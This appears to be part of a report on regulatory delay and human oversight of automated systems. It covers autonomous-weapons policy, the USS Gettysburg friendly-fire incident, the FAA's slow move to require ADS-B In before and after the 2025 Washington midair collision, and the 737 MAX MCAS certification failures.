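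The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though a person does not have to approve every shot. It also requires realistic testing, training that explains what the system can and cannot do, and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The Patriot setup of April 2003, in which an order to get ready caused a launch, would have been hard to reconcile with these requirements.

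Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from this review, but they must still meet the requirement for human judgment. Patriot is often used for this kind of defense.

Hawley doubts that such language has much effect. He writes that Patriot and similar systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users could claim to have met it by putting "a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated system. The statute he cites used a slightly different phrase, "affirmative human decision", and applied to strategic defences against missiles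 early in their flight.

Hawley and his colleagues had proposed a definition in 2006. They wrote that under positive human control, a crew uses conscious reasoning to decide whether to shoot and does not simply accept the computer's recommendation. The department could have used this definition, which came from one of its own laboratories six years before the directive. It would be hard to enforce, though, because an inspector would have to tell whether a crew had thought about an approval or given it by reflex.

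There is also a case for the directive's looser wording, because one policy has to cover many kinds of weapon, and a fixed rule about operators could suit one and make another ineffective. Ridley made a similar case for leaving detail to building codes. For a weapon, the equivalent would be its manuals and training standards, where Hawley found the least progress.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

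The Navy's loss of a jet in the Red Sea shows that having a human decide to fire does not always prevent mistaken attacks. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. On 22 December 2024, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Both aviators in one jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

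The Navy published its investigation 347 days later, with many redactions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which recognises friendly aircraft by their signals, and in Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

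Investigators also blamed training and teamwork. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that one official told investigators the group had never had a chance to learn what did not work and try something else. The officer on watch with the carrier's staff gave no order to stop firing until almost five minutes after the first word of a possible mistake. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

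The findings on automation are more limited. Investigators faulted the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also described an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF system and Link 16 were working. This resembles the trust in automation that Hawley saw in Patriot crews, but the Gettysburg crew's mistake was to trust the identification equipment, and the captain decided to fire.

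The three causes are difficult to separate. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had come on duty in the ship's control room while the jets were returning, and that nobody on that shift knew about the IFF fault. The fault was an equipment failure, but a proper handover could have made it much less dangerous.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning crew members who challenge a doubtful decision, and does not mention equipment. But officers told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet. They said that since the incident the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system, and had started 15 training initiatives. The Navy was therefore working on the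 equipment before it published the investigation, though the aircrew had complained that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

The evidence from a more recent case is weaker. Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s on 1 March 2026. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot, while anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

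### New doctrine in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes a new chapter on the future that describes a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

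This is again supervisory control, contrary to the Defense Science Board's advice on Patriot. The chapter, which is a forecast, acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the revised doctrine does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

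A presidential memorandum released in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report. The deadline was therefore in early September 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. Outsiders may also be slow to learn of a change, since the first press report of the targeting doctrine came about two months after it was approved.

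## Cockpit traffic displays and the 2025 Washington collision, 2008 to 2026

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed the Mark 14 torpedo and also judged the complaints about it. American civil aviation splits those jobs between two agencies. The independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, publishes its findings and makes numbered recommendations to whoever could act on them. The FAA writes the rules and may decline to follow the NTSB's recommendations.

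When the FAA replies to a recommendation, the NTSB grades the reply as acceptable or unacceptable. The NTSB can repeat a recommendation after a later accident, but it cannot compel anyone to follow it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives an example. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to train controllers using two fatal midair collisions as examples. The companies did so to the NTSB's satisfaction. The FAA preferred to teach general good practice, and in 2023 the NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action". The FAA can have fair grounds for refusing a recommendation because, unlike the NTSB, it has to show that a rule is worth its cost.

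Because of this separation, a warning about cockpit traffic displays became public in 2008. The FAA still did not require the displays on 29 January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

### ADS-B and the older warning system

ADS-B stands for Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast. ADS-B Out is a transmitter that broadcasts an aircraft's satellite position, altitude and speed at least once a second. ADS-B In is a receiver, usually with a display that shows the crew where nearby aircraft are and which way they are heading. It can also give spoken warnings with the direction, height and distance of the traffic. Ground stations fill some of the gaps by broadcasting the radar positions of aircraft that have a transponder (a radio that answers radar signals) but no ADS-B Out.

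Large airliners also carry an older system called TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their distance, height and approximate direction from the replies. It has two levels of warning:

- A traffic advisory is a voice calling "Traffic, traffic". Airlines train pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre on this warning alone.
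- A resolution advisory is an instruction such as "Climb, climb". Pilots follow it even if it conflicts with what a controller has said.

During a descent, TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 900 feet. Its designers set a limit because aircraft waiting on the ground to take off were triggering advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could now filter out many of these false alarms, but nobody has lowered the limit. Patriot's automatic mode similarly kept its logic after the conditions it suited no longer held.

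The NTSB called for collision avoidance systems in 1969. The FAA did not issue a rule requiring one, TCAS, in large airliners until January 1989, after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, had killed 82 people.

### From the 2008 letter to the refusal of November 2024

In October 2007 the FAA proposed to require ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In, which it did not consider necessary for safety or efficiency. The NTSB disagreed in a letter dated 14 February 2008, writing that ADS-B In would make an "immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports. The letter was a comment on the proposed rule, though news reports often describe it as the board's first recommendation of ADS-B In.

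The FAA's evaluation of the proposal estimated the additional benefits of ADS-B In at $3.9 billion, or $1.0 billion in present value at a 7 per cent discount rate. The ground equipment would cost $283 million in present value, which left about $700 million to set against the cost of equipping aircraft. The FAA did not estimate that cost because the requirements for ADS-B In were not detailed enough, so nobody could yet say whether a mandate would pass the cost-benefit test.

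Starting with ADS-B Out also made sense, because a display can only show aircraft whose positions are available. In Aviation Today's *Publication Of ADS-B Out Performance Rule Starts The Clock Toward 2020* (2010), an FAA official compared ADS-B Out to the hardware of an iPhone, on which applications could come later. The FAA's final rule, published on 28 May 2010, required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace from 1 January 2020. It did not address ADS-B In, according to *FAA Releases ADS-B Final Rule* (2010), a summary by AEA, an aviation electronics trade association.

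Even ADS-B Out came close to failing the cost-benefit test. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the FAA put the rule's benefits at $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion in present value, and its costs at $2.2 billion or more. The FAA counted savings in fuel and time, lower carbon dioxide emissions and the value of additional flights as benefits, but not avoided collisions. To mandate ADS-B In as well, the FAA would have had to justify a second round of spending by the same aircraft owners.

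In May 2012 the FAA asked an advisory committee how to frame an ADS-B In mandate so that benefits would exceed costs before 2035, according to a letter from the committee. The 23-year horizon suggests that the agency did not expect the equipment to pay for itself soon.

In 2012 Congress directed the FAA to begin writing a rule that would require ADS-B In by 2020 at crowded airports and in crowded airspace. Reagan National Airport in Washington, where the government limits the number of flights, would probably have qualified. In 2014 a standards committee finished the technical standard for the displays, and the FAA planned to propose a rule by 2018 and adopt it in 2022, two years after the date in the law. Congress shares responsibility for the delay with the FAA because it repealed the requirement in 2018, before the FAA had proposed a rule.

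The NTSB returned to the subject after two sightseeing aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019. In May 2021 it recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In and Out, with spoken warnings, for tour operators in busy areas and for all charter and commuter flights. The FAA asked for a meeting to clarify the recommendations, later said it no longer needed one, and refused to adopt them in June 2023. On 6 November 2024, 84 days before the Washington collision, the FAA repeated that its current rules "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety".

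Even if the FAA had accepted the Ketchikan recommendations, they would not have put a display in that airliner, because they covered tour, charter and commuter operators and the airliner was on a scheduled airline flight. The NTSB did not formally recommend ADS-B In for all aircraft in busy airspace until January 2026.

### The collision of 29 January 2025

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National from the south at night with 64 people on board. The controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which meant circling over the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the river on a charted helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

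About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. Poor radio reception kept them from hearing the word "circling", and they did not expect the jet to cross their path. The instructor pilot reported having the jet in sight and asked to use visual separation, in which a pilot takes responsibility for staying clear of another aircraft by watching it. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet.

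About 20 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind". The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The controller was handling helicopters and airliners together, and had 12 aircraft by the last minute and a half. NTSB chair Homendy told the Senate in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that the controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten.

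The NTSB put the FAA first in its statement of probable cause because the agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. A helicopter flying at the full 200 feet along the eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33. The board also blamed heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply it, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to explain altimeter errors to its pilots. It listed the lack of ADS-B In as a contributing factor. Either a display or a better route might have prevented the collision.

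### Near misses that did not change the route

Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. Many of these encounters may have been routine, because the count includes pilots who could see each other and stayed clear. But 85 were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

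The FAA held most of this data but did not use it to look for dangerous places. One of its systems flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none as a near midair collision. The Army had no near-miss reports from the area and did not routinely use the FAA's data.

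After a near miss in 2013 between a regional jet and a military helicopter in the same area, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They later asked for warnings on the helicopter chart where conflicts were likely. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for traffic on the ground.

The rate of TCAS resolution advisories, a common measure of risk, may have missed some of the most dangerous encounters near Reagan National, because TCAS does not issue these advisories at the lowest altitudes, where this collision took place. The airport's rate was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. That ranked it 114th of 257 airports, which would have given an analyst relying on this measure little reason to single it out.

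### Fifty-nine seconds, 48 seconds and 19 seconds

The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It issued a "Traffic, traffic" alert 19 seconds before the collision, when the jet was already too low for a resolution advisory. The pilots were turning towards the runway and slowing down, and the NTSB doubted that they had time to search properly. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

The NTSB used recorded positions to work out what ADS-B In would have added:

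| Crew | Warning available that night | Simulated ADS-B warning |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | "Traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before impact | 59 seconds before, with direction, height and distance, and again at 35 seconds |
| Helicopter | None that the crew could hear | 48 seconds before, from an application on the pilots' tablets |

The additional 40 seconds would have helped the airliner's crew. When investigators put other PSA pilots through the same approach in a simulator, one captain rated the workload at 3 out of 10 while circling and 5 after the final turn. A warning at 59 seconds would have reached the crew before the busiest part of the landing and shown them where to look. In older field trials, traffic alerts made a visual search eight times as effective.

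The helicopter's crew already had a form of ADS-B In. They carried tablets with an application that could show traffic, and data from one tablet shows it was connected to a portable receiver. But pilots in the unit usually strapped their tablets to their thighs and did not look at them during low flight over the river. Their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio, and the helicopter was too noisy for them to hear it otherwise. This evidence supports ADS-B In equipment that pilots can hear and see while flying, which the NTSB went on to recommend.

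Even with a good display, pilots must find the other aircraft and decide what to do. The NTSB did not estimate how likely a display was to have prevented the collision, but it had the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory test systems that give pilots instructions. Allowing TCAS to give resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near miss by more than 65 per cent. A newer system called ACAS Xa, which also uses ADS-B data, cut it by more than 90 per cent with the same 300-foot limit. These figures apply only to this one encounter and assume that the pilots obeyed within five seconds. The old altitude limit therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the missing display.

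### Fifty recommendations and two bills

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts 44 days later, on 14 March 2025. Three days before that removal, the NTSB had recommended a narrower ban that would apply only when certain runways were in use. The NTSB graded the FAA's action as exceeding the recommendation.

In its final report, dated 27 January 2026, the NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible warnings for the crew, wherever it requires ADS-B Out. It also recommended the same for military aircraft. A senior FAA official had told the investigation's hearing that the agency supported such a requirement. But in September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In, according to *NTSB: Third of FAA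 DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA had still not indicated whether it would pursue a rule. It had issued a directive on keeping helicopters and airliners apart, and was reviewing helicopter routes in six major cities.

Congress was considering two bills, the Senate's ROTOR Act and the House's ALERT Act. The ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In on aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree on ADS-B In requirement* (2026) gives the deadline for this as 31 December 2031. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families* (2026), the ROTOR Act passed the Senate but fell one vote short in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House then passed the ALERT Act.

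The two bills differed most on which aircraft they covered and who would settle the details. An NTSB analysis of the ALERT Act found that it required only equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B, which is weaker than requiring working equipment. The bill covered only turbine-powered civil aircraft in much of the airspace. It also left the details to a committee whose recommendations the FAA would have to adopt. The NTSB's investigators thought this section of the bill would seriously harm their efforts to get ADS-B In adopted.

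In October 2026 the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On 17 November leaders from both chambers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. Walsh reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) that they were still negotiating the military provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year.

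The legislation had not become law as of early December 2026. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported that lawmakers had not settled the military provisions, and that the Army had postponed plans to resume training flights near the airport after lawmakers and the NTSB objected.

### Cost, readiness and secrecy

Cost is a stronger objection for small private aircraft than for airliners. A light aircraft carries few people, and its owner has already paid for ADS-B Out. The ROTOR Act therefore allows cheaper options, including portable receivers, for most private aircraft under 12,500 pounds. That seems a reasonable compromise, but the tablets in the Black Hawk show that a portable receiver may help little if the pilot cannot hear it. There is some evidence of savings for airliners. American Airlines has fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 of its Airbus A321s and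 found in trials with the FAA that it made arrivals more efficient.

The equipment was also not ready for every aircraft. At the time of the collision, no certified ADS-B In product existed for the type of jet involved, so PSA could not have bought one. The standard for ACAS Xa had been finished in 2018, but the system was not in service anywhere. Europe did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify there. The version for helicopters was still in draft.

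This objection is partly circular. Manufacturers have less reason to certify equipment that no airline has to buy, and the lack of certified equipment is then used as a reason not to require it. A rule with a distant deadline can solve this problem, as the FAA showed when it gave owners almost ten years to install ADS-B Out. The ROTOR Act would give them about five years.

The military objects that broadcasting an aircraft's position can reveal a sensitive mission. FAA rules allow such flights to stop broadcasting, and the Black Hawk's unit classed even training flights to its mission sites as sensitive. Senator Maria Cantwell, who announced the November agreement with Cruz, replied that military aircraft in shared airspace must meet the same standards as everyone else, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk*.

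Secrecy is a reason to limit ADS-B Out, but it is a much weaker reason to forgo ADS-B In, because receiving a signal does not reveal the receiver's position. The exemption also kept little secret on this flight, since the helicopter's transponder was answering radar signals in its last minutes and its track was visible in public flight databases. The NTSB concluded that the missing ADS-B Out broadcast did not contribute to the collision, because controllers could see the helicopter on radar and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive the broadcast.

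### Nearly 24 years

The delay is easiest to measure from the NTSB's letter, because midair collisions and the limits of pilots' eyesight were familiar long before 2008.

| Event | Date | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB letter calls for ADS-B In | 14 February 2008 | – |
| FAA rule requires only ADS-B Out | 28 May 2010 | 2 years 3 months |
| ADS-B Out rule takes effect | 1 January 2020 | 11 years 10 months |
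| Washington collision | 29 January 2025 | 16 years 11 months |
| Agreement in principle in Congress | 17 November 2026 | 18 years 9 months |
| Deadline in the ROTOR Act | 31 December 2031 | 23 years 10 months |

If the final law keeps the 2031 deadline, the rule will take effect almost 24 years after the remedy was recommended and nearly seven years after the collision. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because until 2020 many aircraft were not yet broadcasting their positions and ADS-B In would have been less useful. But the technical standard for the displays had been ready since 2014, and after 2020 the FAA could no longer argue that ADS-B Out had to come first.

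## The Boeing 737 MAX and assumptions about pilots, 2018 to 2026

The FAA has spent years deciding whether to require cockpit traffic displays, but it can act on a dangerous aircraft within days. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive nine days later. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed because of the same failure mode, killing all 157 people on board. Both Boeing's design and the FAA's directive had relied on pilots to recognise a fault and correct it within seconds.

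### What MCAS did

The FAA certified the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s airliner, in March 2017. Boeing found that the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was already high. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing's solution included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

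NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

1. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

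The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make the system push the nose down repeatedly. To stop this permanently, the pilots had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

### The "major" rating

The American regulation on the safety of aircraft systems is 14 CFR 25.1309. It ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity, on a scale that FAA guidance expresses in rough figures:

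| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, or more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious loss of safety, perhaps a few deaths | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Boeing already used all three levels when it designed the MAX, although the FAA did not write them all into the regulation until 2024. Under FAA guidance from 1988, a failure with a single cause could not generally count as extremely improbable. The design must therefore ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

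The choice of level greatly changes how often a failure is allowed to happen. Suppose 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 14.4 million hours in total. A failure at the limit for "major" would happen 144 times a year, and one at the limit for "catastrophic" about once in 70 years. A manufacturer can accept 144 failures a year only if crews cope with practically all of them.

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major". It assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, counter it with the normal controls, and follow the existing procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser if it continued. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, including "immediate action" by the pilot. Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have triggered airspeed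 and altitude warnings and set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

Boeing relied on one sensor because its analysis had not rated the risk as catastrophic, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. If Boeing had doubted that pilots would respond in time, it would have had to eliminate this single point of failure.

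Boeing had some reason to doubt that pilots would respond quickly enough to a false activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to one. Under FAA guidance, pilots were expected to react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the episode in at least six internal documents but could find no evidence that it had told the FAA.

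### Delegated certification

The FAA authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve much of a new design on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. These employees know the design well, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do without them. But they work for the company whose design they are judging, a milder form of the conflict of interest at the Bureau of Ordnance.

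The FAA also failed to share some information among its own staff. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of changes to the system, but the FAA engineers responsible for certification did not. The agency's first detailed analysis of MCAS came in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. The Department of Transportation OIG criticised the FAA's oversight again in a later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021).

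The Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. Garret Graves, the senior Republican on the aviation subcommittee, objected that investigators were trying to portray a system that had kept billions of people safe as corrupt or broken. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations, and an unfinished FAA review from February 2019 found the same of Boeing's work on MCAS. If the certification did comply, stricter enforcement would not have been enough, and the rules had to change.

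### The directive of 7 November 2018

The Lion Air jet had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, the stick shaker ran throughout, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew then flew to their destination using manual trim. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. That crew repeatedly countered it with the switches on their control wheels, but did not fully counter the last few activations.

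Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued its emergency directive the next day. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave operators three days to revise the flight manual, at an estimated cost of $85 for each of the 45 affected aircraft on the US register. The revision described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure. It stressed that they should set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight.

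The FAA waived public comment because of the danger, and called the directive an "interim action". This was a sensible use of the emergency power, because changing a manual takes only days, much less time than changing flight software. But neither the bulletin nor the directive named MCAS, which Boeing had also left out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing and the FAA had not wanted to burden pilots with unnecessary information. Many MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed until Boeing sent a further message and newspapers reported on it in mid-November.

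On 27 November Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official denied that MCAS had a single point of failure, arguing that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". He expected a software fix in perhaps six weeks. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots had not even known the system was on the aircraft.

### The risk estimate of 3 December 2018

The FAA estimated the remaining risk 26 days after its directive. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the FAA predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 jets if nobody fixed the flaw, though other accounts give 15 as the upper limit. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, as committee chairman Peter DeFazio noted in the House Committee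 on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a December 2019 hearing.

With the flying hours used earlier and a 30-year service life, 15 crashes would be about 35 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The result also depended heavily on how often crews were assumed to fail. If one crew in 100 fails and every failure causes a crash, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations. The same activations would cause 150 crashes if one crew in ten failed.

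The FAA already knew of two flights with false activations, one of which had crashed. If crews failed only once in 100 times, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights was about 2 per cent. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and other crews might have dealt with the fault without anyone hearing of it. But the two flights were a reason to question the assumed failure rate, particularly since the simulator tests behind the original rating had left out most of the warnings.

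The FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft was more defensible than the figure of 15 crashes suggests. The figure was a forecast for decades of flying without a fix, by a fleet far larger than the one in service at the time. The FAA expected Boeing to change the software soon, and the risk over a few months was much lower. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient until the change was made. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, told the hearing that investigators had not yet established the root cause. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he had not known of the estimate. When committee staff asked whether the facts about MCAS had worried him, he said no, because the flight deck's design was based on pilots intervening.

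### The Ethiopian Airlines crash

The second crash happened 123 days after the directive. Soon after take-off the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker went off, the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS pushed the nose down once the flaps were up. The captain only partly corrected the first nose-down movement. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them.

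The stabiliser was still set nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns to hold the aircraft level. The data show two brief electric adjustments to the stabiliser about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

The NTSB took this account from the preliminary accident report, and it partly supports both sides. The crew apparently departed from the directive by turning the motor back on, and Boeing's chief executive partly blamed pilots for not following procedures completely. But the crew had also apparently taken the directive's main step and were still struggling to control the aircraft. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the shock of a sudden emergency was "huge" and interfered with a pilot's ability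 to analyse it. The House staff's report cites a dissertation which found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds after such a shock to regain their full mental abilities.

The NTSB noted that designers should limit the consequences of human error, though it did not assess the pilots' conduct. Its argument is stronger than Boeing's because the three crews known to have faced the fault each responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed.

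### Redesign, recommendations and a new law

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019. After that, changes came at very different speeds:

| Step | Date | Time since the Lion Air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive | 7 November 2018 | 9 days |
| Grounding order | 13 March 2019 | 135 days |
| NTSB recommendations on pilot response | 19 September 2019 | 325 days |
| Return-to-service directive | 18 November 2020 | 2 years |
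| Certification law | 27 December 2020 | 2 years 2 months |
| Rule on system safety assessments | 27 August 2024 | 5 years 10 months |

Boeing had hoped to finish the fix in about six weeks, but it took two years. Matthew Kiefer, a member of an independent board that reviewed it, described four main software changes at the December 2019 hearing. The system now compares both sensors and disables the automatic function if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also tracks the pilots' corrections, limits how far it can push the nose down, and has the flight computers check each other's commands. The return-to-service directive, as summarised by the FAA (2020), required the new software, revised crew procedures, changes to the stabiliser's wiring, a sensor test and a check flight before each aircraft returned to service. The FAA approved these changes itself and delegated none of the approval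 to Boeing.

The redesign dealt with only one aircraft type, but the NTSB also wanted changes for other large airliners. In its seven recommendations, it asked the FAA to require manufacturers of all such aircraft to reconsider any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Manufacturers should account for every alert that might sound at the same time. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking such assumptions, write those methods into its rules, and require systems that show pilots which action to take first.

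An FAA team had already raised one of these concerns in 1996, when it found that multiple alerts could make it hard for a crew to identify the main failure. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry also warned that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and it called the existing qualitative methods not "very satisfactory". Measured from when the cause was known, the delay in dealing with pilot assumptions began long before Boeing designed MCAS.

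Congress responded by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 115 required the FAA to revise its safety assessment requirements, including by making manufacturers use realistic pilot response times.

### The 2024 rule and its long wait

In August 2024 the FAA revised 25.1309 and related regulations. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) shows that this work began in the 1990s, long before the crashes. In May 1996 the agency gave part of the task to a working group of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which industry and other outsiders help draft rules. The group had proposed new wording for 25.1309 by about 2002, and European regulators adopted it in October 2003.

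The FAA initially waited because several working groups had recommended different criteria for latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices when they occur. A latent failure may do no harm until something else breaks, so the rules need to limit how long it can go undetected. In 2006 the FAA asked a new group to produce one set of criteria for all systems, and the group reported in May 2010. This explains the first eight years of the delay, but not the 12 and a half years the FAA then took to publish a proposal, in December 2022.

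The wait probably did less harm than its length suggests, because the FAA had already imposed many of the same requirements on individual designs through special conditions. American manufacturers also had to meet the European rules to sell aircraft in Europe, so the FAA could conclude that the final rule added little or no cost, which made the American cost-benefit test much easier to pass.

Issuing the rule earlier might not have prevented the crashes. It was mainly meant to control latent failures, whereas the trouble with MCAS was that it relied on one sensor and on pilots responding quickly. A manufacturer could still have rated a false activation as "major" by assuming that pilots would respond quickly.

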